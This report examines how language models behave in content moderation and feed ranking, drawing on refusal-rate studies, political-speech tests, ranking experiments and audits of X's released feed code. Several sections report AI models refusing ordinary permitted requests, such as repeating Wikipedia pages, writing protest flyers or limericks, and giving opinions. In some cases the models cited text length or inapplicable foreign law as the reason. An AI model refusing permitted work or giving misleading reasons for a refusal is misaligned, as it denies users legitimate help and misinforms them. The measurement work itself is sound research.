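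### Shifts that nobody announced

Dai and colleagues monitored chat models as well as OpenAI's moderation service. Every two weeks between July and September 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and, after its release in August, GPT-5 to repeat the Wikipedia pages word for word. They tested DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek about 2.5%.

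Refusal rates rose sharply on two topics. GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages about Israel's global image on August 18 and 60% by September 1, while GPT-5's refusal rate for those pages didn't change. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change on either topic.

These percentage increases represent only a few pages. The researchers collected about ten pages per topic, and the rise on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Repeating a request can also change the answer. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, though it hadn't refused that page in the regular runs. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. Dai and colleagues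 conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase.

The cause is harder to establish. The researchers note that Texas was passing a law on abortion pills that week and that ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news in late August. But they were tracking 52 categories on several systems, and some controversial subject is in the news every week, so a few jumps would probably coincide with a relevant event by chance.

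Refusing to repeat a page is also different from classifying it. In about 70% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. The moderation service, the only real classifier in the study, behaves the same way between published updates, so a platform that used it would have avoided these shifts. A platform that prompts a general model to judge posts may still see them, because the supplier can change the model while the platform's written rule stays the same.

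The systems also differed in which subjects they treated as sensitive. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects heavily censored in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American politicians, especially Biden. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even from the same company.

### Refusing to write a protest flyer

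In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board published a larger test of political speech, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Researchers sent ten commercial models requests about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent each request five times in March 2026, in English, from an internet address in Australia.

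Two of the seven requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). On average, the models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) reports a 45% refusal rate for China. The table shows some of the models, each of which received up to 200 such requests per group of places.

| Requests for criticism refused | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
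|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast had almost none. It also didn't extend to every kind of request. The models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion on a government for both groups. They refused over 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence, with little difference between the groups.

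The models' opinions suggest caution more than sympathy for restrictive governments. The models were more likely to say that a user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to advise against protesting a restrictive one. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers advising against protests of restrictive governments, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Some refusals to write flyers cited local law, including Thailand's ban on insulting the king, which doesn't apply to a user in Australia.

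The Oversight Board says that it can't determine the cause and that a model's stated reason isn't reliable evidence of it. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan doesn't enforce laws against criticizing its authorities, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to do so, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The models may have learned to be careful about places that people often describe as politically sensitive, whatever their laws.

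The test measured whether models would write criticism, not how they would judge posts written by others. The refusal rates of 59% for Claude and 30% for Llama therefore don't show what share of posts criticising the Chinese government a classifier built on either model would remove. A model may refuse to write a flyer because it could get the user into trouble, yet correctly label the same flyer as permitted. The results do show that a country's name can change how some models treat otherwise identical political requests, so classifiers built on those models might show the same bias. A researcher could easily test this by giving the same models the flyers they did write, along with an ordinary policy on incitement, and comparing the flags by country.

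The figures may also understate what people experience in a chatbot, because the researchers queried the models directly, with the hosting companies' extra content filters off. Lipphardt et al. (2026) report that moderation is consistently stricter in chatbots' web interfaces than through direct access.

The researchers used CoPE, Zentropi's small moderation model, to sort the 13,524 responses into refusals and answers. It agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. CoPE does much worse on hate speech and harassment, probably because people disagree about those more than about whether a chatbot has refused a request.

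### Ratings for outlets and labels for advertisers

Some systems rate the publisher instead of the story. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, wrote prompts based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combined language models' answers into a rating of an outlet's factual accuracy and political bias. Rating outlets is attractive when news breaks, before anyone has had time to check the claims, but it puts an accurate story from a badly rated outlet at a disadvantage. A model probably has little information about a small local newspaper, so its rating may rest on superficial signs or guesswork.

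*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text have already learned how credible various news brands are supposed to be, and that this affects their judgments. A platform using such a model may therefore get credibility ratings it didn't ask for. The test covered eight outlets, mainly English-language ones. The paper also raises the possibility that someone could put a trusted brand on a false story to help it spread, or a distrusted brand on a true one to suppress it.

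Testing these ratings requires comparing them with ratings from another source. *Brand-as-Memory* uses Media Bias/Fact Check, and warns that the site's scores are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses NewsGuard, whose journalists score websites from 0 to 100. A match with either source shows only that the model agrees with that rater, and the ratings may have been in the model's training data. The 2025 paper also bases an outlet's political leaning on whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. A newspaper's measured leaning can therefore shift to the right if its left-wing readers stop sharing its links, even when its coverage stays the same.

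Brand-safety software marks pages that a company wouldn't want its advertisements to appear beside. An airline may want to avoid an accurate report of a plane crash, even if it doesn't think the report is harmful. The label is correct, but the newspaper still loses income for covering the crash. If brand-safety classifiers react to violence as broadly as OpenAI's moderation service did on Wikipedia, a newspaper that reports on courts and wars would lose more than one that reviews restaurants. However, Dai and colleagues didn't test an advertising product, and advertisers can exempt outlets they trust.

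### Who decides the right answer

When a classifier disagrees with a test's answer key, the key may be wrong. *GLiGuard* reports that a notable portion of its model's false positives were debatable, such as requests about covert poisoning that the benchmark had labelled safe. *CourtGuard* describes the reverse, in which annotators had marked factual, balanced text as a violation and the developers thought their system was right to pass it. These corrections may well be fair, but in both papers the people deciding between the model and the annotators had built the model.

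More careful labelling would fix many such cases, but not all. People who agree on every fact about a post may still disagree about whether calling a politician a traitor is abuse or ordinary argument. With a majority vote, the label reflects the more common view among the annotators. With a detailed policy, it reflects the view of whoever wrote the policy, and using labels from GPT-4.1 leaves the decision to another model. None of these methods is neutral, though readers can at least see which view was chosen if the policy is published.

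Regulators will run into the same difficulty. According to Calvert, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. A distorted answer is fairly easy to define when the question is about a polling date, but much harder to define when a model has to classify a post about immigration as hateful or not.

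Testers can avoid this problem by changing only the political side of a post and checking whether the verdict changes. They then don't need to know the right verdict, only that it should be the same for both versions. In a similar experiment with added phrases, Wang and colleagues found slightly more wrong flags in discussions of Republicans than of Democrats, but the gap stayed under one percentage point. This gap is weak evidence of a default lean and is far smaller than the gaps Civelli and colleagues produced with extreme personas. Swapping sides works best for insults and slogans and works badly for factual claims, because "Republicans voted against the bill" may be true when the same sentence about Democrats is false.

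## Experiments on ranking

A classifier can judge each post on its own, but a ranking system has to compare posts to order them. Platforms can also use a language model for ranking, and it then affects every post in the feed, including those nobody suspects of breaking a rule. Some researchers have studied which posts language models rank highest. Others have reordered real feeds and measured the effects on readers.

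### Ten posts out of a hundred

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had told the survey company YouGov their age, race, politics and six other characteristics. In most earlier studies, researchers guessed these characteristics from people's posts or profiles, which is circular if the ranking model responds to the same clues.

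The researchers sorted the posts by date into 100 pools of 100. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked the ten "most relevant" posts from every pool. The opening instruction had six versions. The neutral one just said to rank the posts, and the others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get engagement, inform people or provoke debate. The models saw the text alone or with one of four additions: details of the account, the post's likes and retweets, both of these, or both plus the author's survey answers. The researchers tested all 90 combinations of model, instruction and available information on the same pools.

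Posts about news and social concerns made up 34.7% of the total. When the models were given the neutral instruction and only the text of the posts, this share was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among the rest. This works out at about 60% of the chosen posts and 32% of the others, so a post on these topics had a 17% chance of selection and any other post about 6%. The models were also more likely to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts.

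This result is the opposite of what people fear when they say language models will bury the news. However, a model asked what is relevant and a model asked what is risky may react to the same features in opposite ways. A report of a killing would probably rank higher in this test because it is negative and about a serious subject. But OpenAI's moderation service flagged neutral Wikipedia pages because they described violence. A platform could use one model to judge both relevance and risk, and the report's final rank would depend on how much weight the platform gave each judgment.

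The influence of a post's topic also depended on the ranking instruction. Topic explained 11.4% of the variation in the models' choices when they were told to pick posts that would provoke debate, but only 1.0% for posts that would go viral. A platform could therefore remove much of the advantage of news by rewriting one sentence of the instruction. In this test, "news" described a post's subject rather than its publisher, and the typical author was not a newspaper but an ordinary user with 133 followers.

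### Which authors gained places

The table shows how the models' choices affected some groups of authors when the models saw only the text. Each gap is again the difference between chosen posts and those passed over, averaged over the six instructions. For Black authors, the range covers the three models.

| Authors | Gap in percentage points | Models for which a gap remained after controls for content |
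|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +3.8 | All three |
| Centrist | −4.9 | Two |
| Centre-right | −2.4 | All three |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 | None |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7 | Claude only |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 | All three |
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 | All three |

The researchers controlled for the topic, length, tone and other measured features of the posts to test whether an author's group still predicted selection. These controls are needed because topics can differ between groups. News and social concerns made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24, so any model that favours news will select older authors more often, even without information about their age. Across all groups and models, 78 gaps in selection were statistically significant before the controls. The controls shrank the typical gap by about a third, and 25 gaps stopped being significant.

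Black authors made up 8.6% of the panel. If they wrote the same share of the posts, the gaps mean they lost between 17% and 28% of the places they would have had in an even selection. The measured features could account for this loss for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini, but left part of it unexplained for Claude. The unexplained part may reflect dialect, which affects many classifiers and which the researchers didn't measure. The panel had only 86 Black authors, so it is risky to read much into a difference between models.

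Centrists did worst when the models were told to look for debate, with a gap of 7.9 points. The gap was 2.3 points for viral posts and 7.8 for informative ones, so asking for informative posts isn't a safe alternative. The debate instruction also favoured men by 11.5 points, while the viral one slightly favoured women.

Telling the models who wrote each post changed little, so hiding authors' identities wouldn't remove the gaps. Showing the models likes and retweets had a larger effect. When the models saw only the text, they chose posts from accounts with 57,000 followers on average and passed over posts from accounts with 6,300. When they also saw likes and retweets, the average for chosen posts rose to 116,000. A few very large accounts dominate these averages, but a shift toward larger accounts is bad for a small newspaper, whose stories start with few likes.

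Pagan and colleagues tested ranking on its own, without the personalisation and repeated feedback of a real feed. All three models are also at least a generation old, though a platform that ranks billions of posts may still prefer models of that size and cost.

### Sorting a feed by harm

A platform can also ask a language model to order posts by how harmful they are. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025), Oak, Haroon and colleagues tested this on simulated feeds of 20 items. They showed the model two items at a time and asked which was more harmful, allowing "none" as an answer. An item got a point each time the model picked it, and the items with the most points went to the bottom of the feed.

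The researchers used YouTube videos that experts and paid workers had labelled for six kinds of harm, including hate, clickbait and "addictive" material. They also used two sets of comments, one labelled for toxicity and the other for hate speech. Most tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. The table gives results for feeds in which 30% of the items were harmful. The order score runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, and each place in the feed counts half as much as the one above it.

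| | Place of first harmful video | Order score, YouTube | Order score, toxicity | Order score, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Perspective | 3.5 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, no definition of harm | 5.0 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, with a definition | 5.4 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Perfect order | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

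The language model clearly did better than the two moderation services on YouTube videos, but neither service was built to detect clickbait. On toxicity, both services did slightly better than the language model, though Perspective may have been trained on those comments. Even on YouTube, the gain looks modest compared with a perfect order, which would put all 14 harmless videos in a feed of 20 above the six harmful ones. GPT-3.5 moved the first harmful video from about third place to fifth, so nine or ten harmless videos still ranked below it.

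Oak and colleagues didn't examine which harmless items those were. Both measures in the table depend only on where the harmful items are, so two harmless items, such as a news report and a cooking video, could swap places without changing either score. In their remarks on ethics, Oak and colleagues warn that the method might marginalise minority perspectives or controversial opinions, but they don't test for this.

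This method poses a particular risk to news. The definition of harm in the prompt lists "violent content" and has no exception for reporting. Without the definition, the model applies whatever idea of harm it acquired in training. Comparing items in pairs can also repeat one mistake many times. If the model rates a report of a stabbing as more harmful than a recipe, it will probably also rate it as more harmful than a football clip, and the report could lose all 19 comparisons.

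### How to measure amplification

To tell whether a ranking system helps or hurts a publisher, researchers need a comparison, and Twitter had an unusually good one. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed.

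They defined reach as the number of people who saw at least one of a given set of posts. Seeing a post meant that at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If *r* is the share of users with ranked feeds whom the posts reached, and *c* is the share of users with chronological feeds, then

amplification = *r* / *c* − 1.

If a newspaper's posts reach 6% of people with ranked feeds and 5% of people with chronological ones, its amplification is 20%. If the ranked figure is 2.5% instead, its amplification is −50%.

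Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was not significant. But when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no link with party.

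Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose each of a party's two politicians reaches 100 people in chronological feeds and 200 in ranked ones, so each has an amplification of 100%. If the two reached the same 100 people before and reach separate groups of 200 now, the party's reach has grown from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If they reached separate groups before and reach the same 200 people now, the party's reach is still 200, an amplification of 0%. The measured amplification of a newspaper with several accounts could also vary widely depending on whether researchers measure the accounts together or separately.

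Huszár and colleagues also measured the amplification of links to news articles, which is closer to a measure of a single publisher's reach. Among outlets the ratings company AllSides placed on the left, amplification was 12% overall, 16% for Vox and −2% for BuzzFeed News. The pattern across the political spectrum depended partly on whose ratings the researchers used.

Sharing between the two groups of users probably makes the measured difference too small. If ranking shows a story to someone who then reposts it, that person's followers may see the repost in a chronological feed. Ranking then also increases the story's reach in the comparison group.

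### Fewer newsrooms and more activists on X

Twitter has since become X, with a different owner and algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The table shows what share of those posts came from different kinds of account.

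| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| – liberal | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| – conservative | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

News organisations' share was 58% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and activists' share was 27% higher. The shares of liberal and conservative outlets fell by almost the same proportion, so political leaning doesn't explain the drop. A preference for popular posts might explain it. Posts in the chronological feed had 2,781 likes on average, while those in the algorithmic feed had 13,212, and few news stories get that many.

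The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post often, as many newsrooms do. A platform could reasonably decide that a reader who follows one busy newspaper and thirty friends doesn't want the newspaper to fill half the feed. Some of the 58% drop may therefore come from removing an advantage that newsrooms had only because they posted so much.

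Huszár and colleagues counted links to articles, whoever shared them, while Gauthier and colleagues counted posts by the outlets themselves, so the difference between their results doesn't show that the platform turned against news between 2020 and 2023. In 2023 the algorithm showed slightly more political content than the chronological feed, but far less from newsrooms. Because a feed can include many posts about the news but few from news outlets, language models' tendency to favor news as a topic may not help newspapers.

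The ranking affected readers too. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.11 standard deviations towards conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change, perhaps because they kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch significantly changed how many news outlets people followed, so a newspaper that lost readers because of the algorithm wouldn't have seen the loss in its follower count.

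These results describe the algorithm as a whole. X may have applied risk labels to some of the posts, but the researchers couldn't see them.

### Demoting hostile politics

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing a label in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025 and used a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they read. A language model picked out political posts, then checked each for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of them got the label.

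In the summer of 2024, the researchers ran two parallel ten-day experiments with a total of 1,256 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. After that, in the experiment with 727 participants, it moved labelled posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Afterwards, this group rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than a comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other experiment, with 529 participants, people who saw more labelled posts rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are small and uncertain (the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but both are in the expected direction. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X.

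Before the changes, the label applied to 33% of the political posts in participants' feeds and nearly 11% of all posts. The extension demoted a mean of 85 posts per person per day, with a median of 22. Piccardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. They didn't report how many of the demoted posts came from newsrooms, or how many quoted hostility in order to report it. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team chose not to remove posts because of possible concerns about censorship, but posts demoted this far still lose most of their audience.

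*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which used a similar extension to test five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X. It involved 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 election. One system added posts from 95 news sources chosen for their credibility and political range, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It did not add posts from other outlets, however good their reporting. This system reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations, but it didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

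Stray and colleagues point out that their design can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Publishers and politicians might then write differently to suit the new ranking, which they had no reason to do when only a few thousand volunteers' feeds changed.

### What one label costs one publisher

None of these experiments shows how many readers a newspaper loses because a classifier gave its story a risk label. The tests of language models' rankings involved no readers. The experiment with Twitter's control group and the 2023 experiment on X compared entire algorithms, in which a risk label is at most one of many inputs. The browser extensions changed the effect of particular labels, but the researchers tracked readers, not publishers.

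*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* found that engagement per article fell significantly after fact-checkers rated two or more of a website's links false. But people made those ratings, not a classifier, and engagement isn't the same as reach. Readers may also have lost interest in the websites for other reasons.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is a better model. It studied Facebook comments scored by a classifier for violence and incitement, the kind that gave the newspaper's protest story its 0.62. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are much alike, so any sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the platform's action. Using data on 412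 million comments, the researchers found that deletion made commenters less likely to break the rules later, while hiding had little effect. They didn't count how many people saw the comments. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) used the same kind of comparison for machine flags on Wikipedia edits, and notes that this method doesn't require experimenting on users without their consent.

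The same method could measure how many readers news stories lose when they are demoted. Suppose a platform demotes posts that score above 0.60. News stories that score just below this get 10,000 views on average, and those just above get 7,000. Because other systems also make decisions, the platform demotes 80% of the stories just above the threshold and 10% of those just below. The gap of 3,000 views comes from a difference of 70 percentage points in the chance of demotion, so demotion reduces a story's views by an estimated 3,000 / 0.7, or about 4,300.

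Comparing stories just above and below a classifier's threshold wouldn't work everywhere. Meta says that the size of a demotion can depend on the classifier's confidence, so there may be no sudden drop to measure. A single local newspaper would also have too few stories near the threshold, and the estimate would apply only to stories near it.

A randomised experiment could avoid these problems. The platform would label the story as usual, but demote it for only a random half of the readers who might see it. If each half has 10,000 readers, and 14% see the story with the demotion compared with 20% without it, the demotion has reduced the story's audience by 30%. With groups this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one percentage point, so even one story could be enough to measure the effect.

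The platform would have to limit sharing between the halves, because sharing would shrink the difference between them, as it did at Twitter. It could assign whole communities of connected users to the same condition, but it would then need far more people. It should also use only stories that qualified people have already judged to be permitted. Otherwise it would knowingly show some readers posts that might be harmful, and the result would mix mistaken demotions with correct ones. The result for one newspaper wouldn't predict the effect of removing wrong labels from all newspapers at once, because they would then compete for the same places in the feed.

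Even this wouldn't show that using a language model caused the demotion, since an older classifier might have flagged the same story. The platform could add a third group of readers, for whom it demoted the story only if the older classifier flagged it. Comparing the three groups over many stories would show how many more readers newspapers lose with the language model than with the older classifier.

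Outsiders can't run this experiment with a browser extension, because an extension can record the order of a feed but not the risk labels behind it. Researchers could label news stories with an open guard model and demote them in volunteers' feeds, but they would have to choose how far to demote them, and that choice would mostly determine how many readers the stories lost.

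## What released code and company documents show

A platform's code can show which risk labels exist and what happens to a post that gets one, which a browser extension can't. Few outsiders have read such code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, inspected source code. X has published much of the code behind its feed. Meta has published descriptions of its systems and some test results, but not the code.

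### Reading X's code from the feed backwards

X first released parts of its code in March 2023. Elon Musk, its owner, said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In a September 2025 update, X added Grok, its own language model, to the code for the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a reader follows with posts from accounts they don't. Bekavac and Mayer audited this version, which has about 615,000 lines.

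Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles X's finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, a method they call a backwards walk. For example, the feed code contains a filter that drops posts labelled as spam, and the filter reads those labels from storage. Another program has Grok judge each post and saves the result there, but X hasn't released that program or the instructions it gives Grok. Bekavac and Mayer call this a dead end, meaning something the running code depends on but the release doesn't contain.

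They also checked whether the 2025 feed uses each piece of code. X had left old code in the repository that refers to 36 settings that no longer exist, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. Nothing in the 2025 feed runs these filters, so their presence in the repository doesn't show that X hides links to its competitors. In early 2023, the code also multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. These boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input and may rank these authors higher because of it.

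Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts that do run into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The age limit for posts |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The penalty for posts from strangers |
| III. Interface only | That the code requests a judgment, and what form the answer takes | Grok's labels |
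| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into feeds |

The parts that matter most for filtering and ranking are in the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in all. Two are the ranking models themselves, and two are measures of users' interests and reputations. Three concern Grok: how it produces labels, how X defines them, and which topic each topic score refers to. Another three concern evergreen posts and a video carousel. One is that X doesn't show who assigns three of its four kinds of verification badge. The last two are the 30 weights that determine what raises a post's rank and the switches that turn whole components on or off.

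### Grok's thirteen labels

When the Grok layer is on, it attaches 13 pieces of information to each post. Four are verdicts on whether the post is gory, sexual, spam or violent, and each has a filter that can remove the post from the feed. Two others rate quality, with a "low quality" label and a score for "slop" (slang for worthless content, especially if AI produced it). Most of the rest describe features of the post, such as its topic. The labels also feed into the ranking model and a multiplier applied to the model's score.

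The release doesn't define these labels, so an outsider can't tell whether X intends "violent" to cover only posts that promote violence or any post that describes it. If Grok labelled a local newspaper's protest story "violent" because the headline quotes a threat, the filter would remove the story from the For You feed, not just lower its rank. "Low quality" is just as unclear, and given Törnberg's results on professional tone, that label could penalise African American English.

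The Grok layer and its four filters are all off in the released code. All 30 ranking weights are also zero, which would give every post a score of zero. X must therefore set its real values elsewhere, and it may have turned on the Grok layer there too, so the released code doesn't show whether the live feed uses it. Musk said in May 2025 that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm, but that doesn't show which labels are in use.

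One of the 13 is a political label, whose values include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, it is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, since no filter, multiplier or model input uses the label. But the code can count how many left, right and neutral posts it serves to each reader and log the counts with the reader's user ID, though this logging is also off by default. If X turned it on, it would have a record of the political mix of posts served to each reader, which other, unreleased programs could use.

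Grok labels each post once, and X saves the label. The same model might label the same post differently if run again, so an auditor reconstructing a past decision would need the saved label as well as the prompt and the model's weights. In principle, X's 2023 classifiers didn't have this problem. A researcher with full access to the older abuse classifier could have rerun it and got the same answer each time, though X published its training code and eight categories but not its weights or data.

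### Two multipliers and an age limit

A post can lose readers on X without any risk label. Suppose the newspaper sees a false rumour about the protest and corrects it in a reply. For a reader who doesn't follow the newspaper, the released code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 again because it is a reply:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

A reply with a score of 0.80 therefore drops to 0.45. If the multiplier based on Grok's labels were 0.5, the score would drop again, to about 0.23. The 0.75 multipliers are defaults that X can override, and the 0.5 is made up for this example, because the release doesn't show X's live values. The code still shows that small penalties multiply, and the newspaper would see only the combined result.

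The age limit is one of the few rules that the released code shows in full. Before ranking, the code discards every post more than 48 hours old. It calculates a post's age from its ID, which records when the author posted it, so time spent under a wrong label counts towards the 48 hours. If X withheld a story from the feed and cleared it 47 hours after it was posted, the story would have one hour left. If X cleared it after 49 hours, it could no longer appear in the ranked feed, although it would still be on the newspaper's page.

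A backlog can easily cause such a delay. In the earlier example of an overloaded review queue, a story flagged at 1 a.m. on the second day would wait just over 48 hours. The release doesn't show how long X's reviews take or whether it withholds posts during them. For most posts, the limit does little further harm, because the typical tweet has lost nearly all its audience after a day. It matters more for posts that people would have kept sharing, such as a long investigation. The newspaper could post the story again to get a new ID, but the classifier might well flag it again.

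### What X released in 2026

In January 2026, X published a rewritten version of the program in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse it, because they had already begun their audit and X's help pages still referred to the older version, so their results may not describe how the feed works now. According to PPC Land (2026), Musk promised an update every four weeks, but the first release left out the ranking weights and the trained model.

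Larger releases followed in May and August. In the introduction to the May version, X (2026) describes a new component called Grox, which classifies posts by topic, detects spam and enforces policies. Mehmet Aras, a developer who read the code, found that one Grox classifier gives each post a quality score and a slop score, and that another rates replies from 0 to 3. Aras points out in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the folder that should contain the prompts was missing.

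The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It included the ranking weights, which answers one of Bekavac and Mayer's questions for the new system. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0. If a reader has a 2% chance of replying to a post, replies now add 0.10 to its score instead of 0.27. This change may reduce the reach of both political stories that start arguments and posts written to provoke arguments.

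| 2025 code | 2026 code |
|---|---|
| Grok labels posts, but X withholds the prompts and definitions | Grox labels posts, and X still withholds the prompts |
| Ranking weights all zero | Weights published in August |
| No ranking model | A small trained model, while the live one is larger |
| Posts over 48 hours old excluded | Old posts still excluded, but X's introduction doesn't give the limit |
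| Posts from strangers multiplied by 0.75 | Posts from strangers still adjusted |
| Political label counted but not used in ranking | Not among the outputs that Aras lists |

The last row doesn't show that X dropped the political label, because Aras lists the outputs of only one classifier.

A comment in the code says that X excluded the prompts "to reduce gameability", meaning that spammers could use them to avoid detection. That is a reasonable worry about spam, but a weaker argument for hiding the definition of "low quality", which honest authors could use to work out why their posts were demoted.

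Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, objected more broadly to the January release, arguing that any political preference now lies in the trained model rather than in readable code. The model learns from replies and likes which posts hold attention, so it could favour angry ones even if no programmer wrote a rule to do so. X has since released a small model that lets outsiders test for this, but Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) notes that X uses a larger one in production.

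### Demotion without a label

In August, X also announced a tool that lets users download the labels on their account and posts. Social Media Today reports that X is testing it with a random group of accounts at least a year old. The tool could help these users detect demotions, if every demotion left a label.

Clayton Bax, a blogger who read the August code, describes an exception in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026). When Grok gives a reply the lowest score in a thread that involves an account with more than 15,000 followers, the code normally marks the reply as risky and saves a ranking score of zero. If the reply's author has a high reputation score or a government badge, the code skips the label but still saves the zero. The reply could then drop in the ranking with no label for the tool to show. This might happen to a national newspaper's replies, but a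 local paper probably wouldn't have a high enough reputation score.

Bax hadn't seen the tool's output, which may include more than labels, and only X knows how often the exemption applies. The finding also comes from one person's reading of the code, though Bax names the files and version so that anyone can check it.

In the same code, a language model doesn't always have the final say. To detect coordinated spam, a model reads a thread and picks out suspicious replies. Ordinary code then discards the result if the model picked only one reply, if the newest reply isn't among those it picked, or if the original poster had already answered the newest reply's author. These checks probably prevent many false positives. The system also doesn't look for coordinated spam under posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so a very small newsroom gets less protection but also runs less risk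 of error. The model may not be Grok, because the code refers to Google's Gemma family.

All these findings are about published code. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the same code on its servers, let alone with the same settings.

### What Meta has announced

Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Each system would take over only after it had consistently done better than existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

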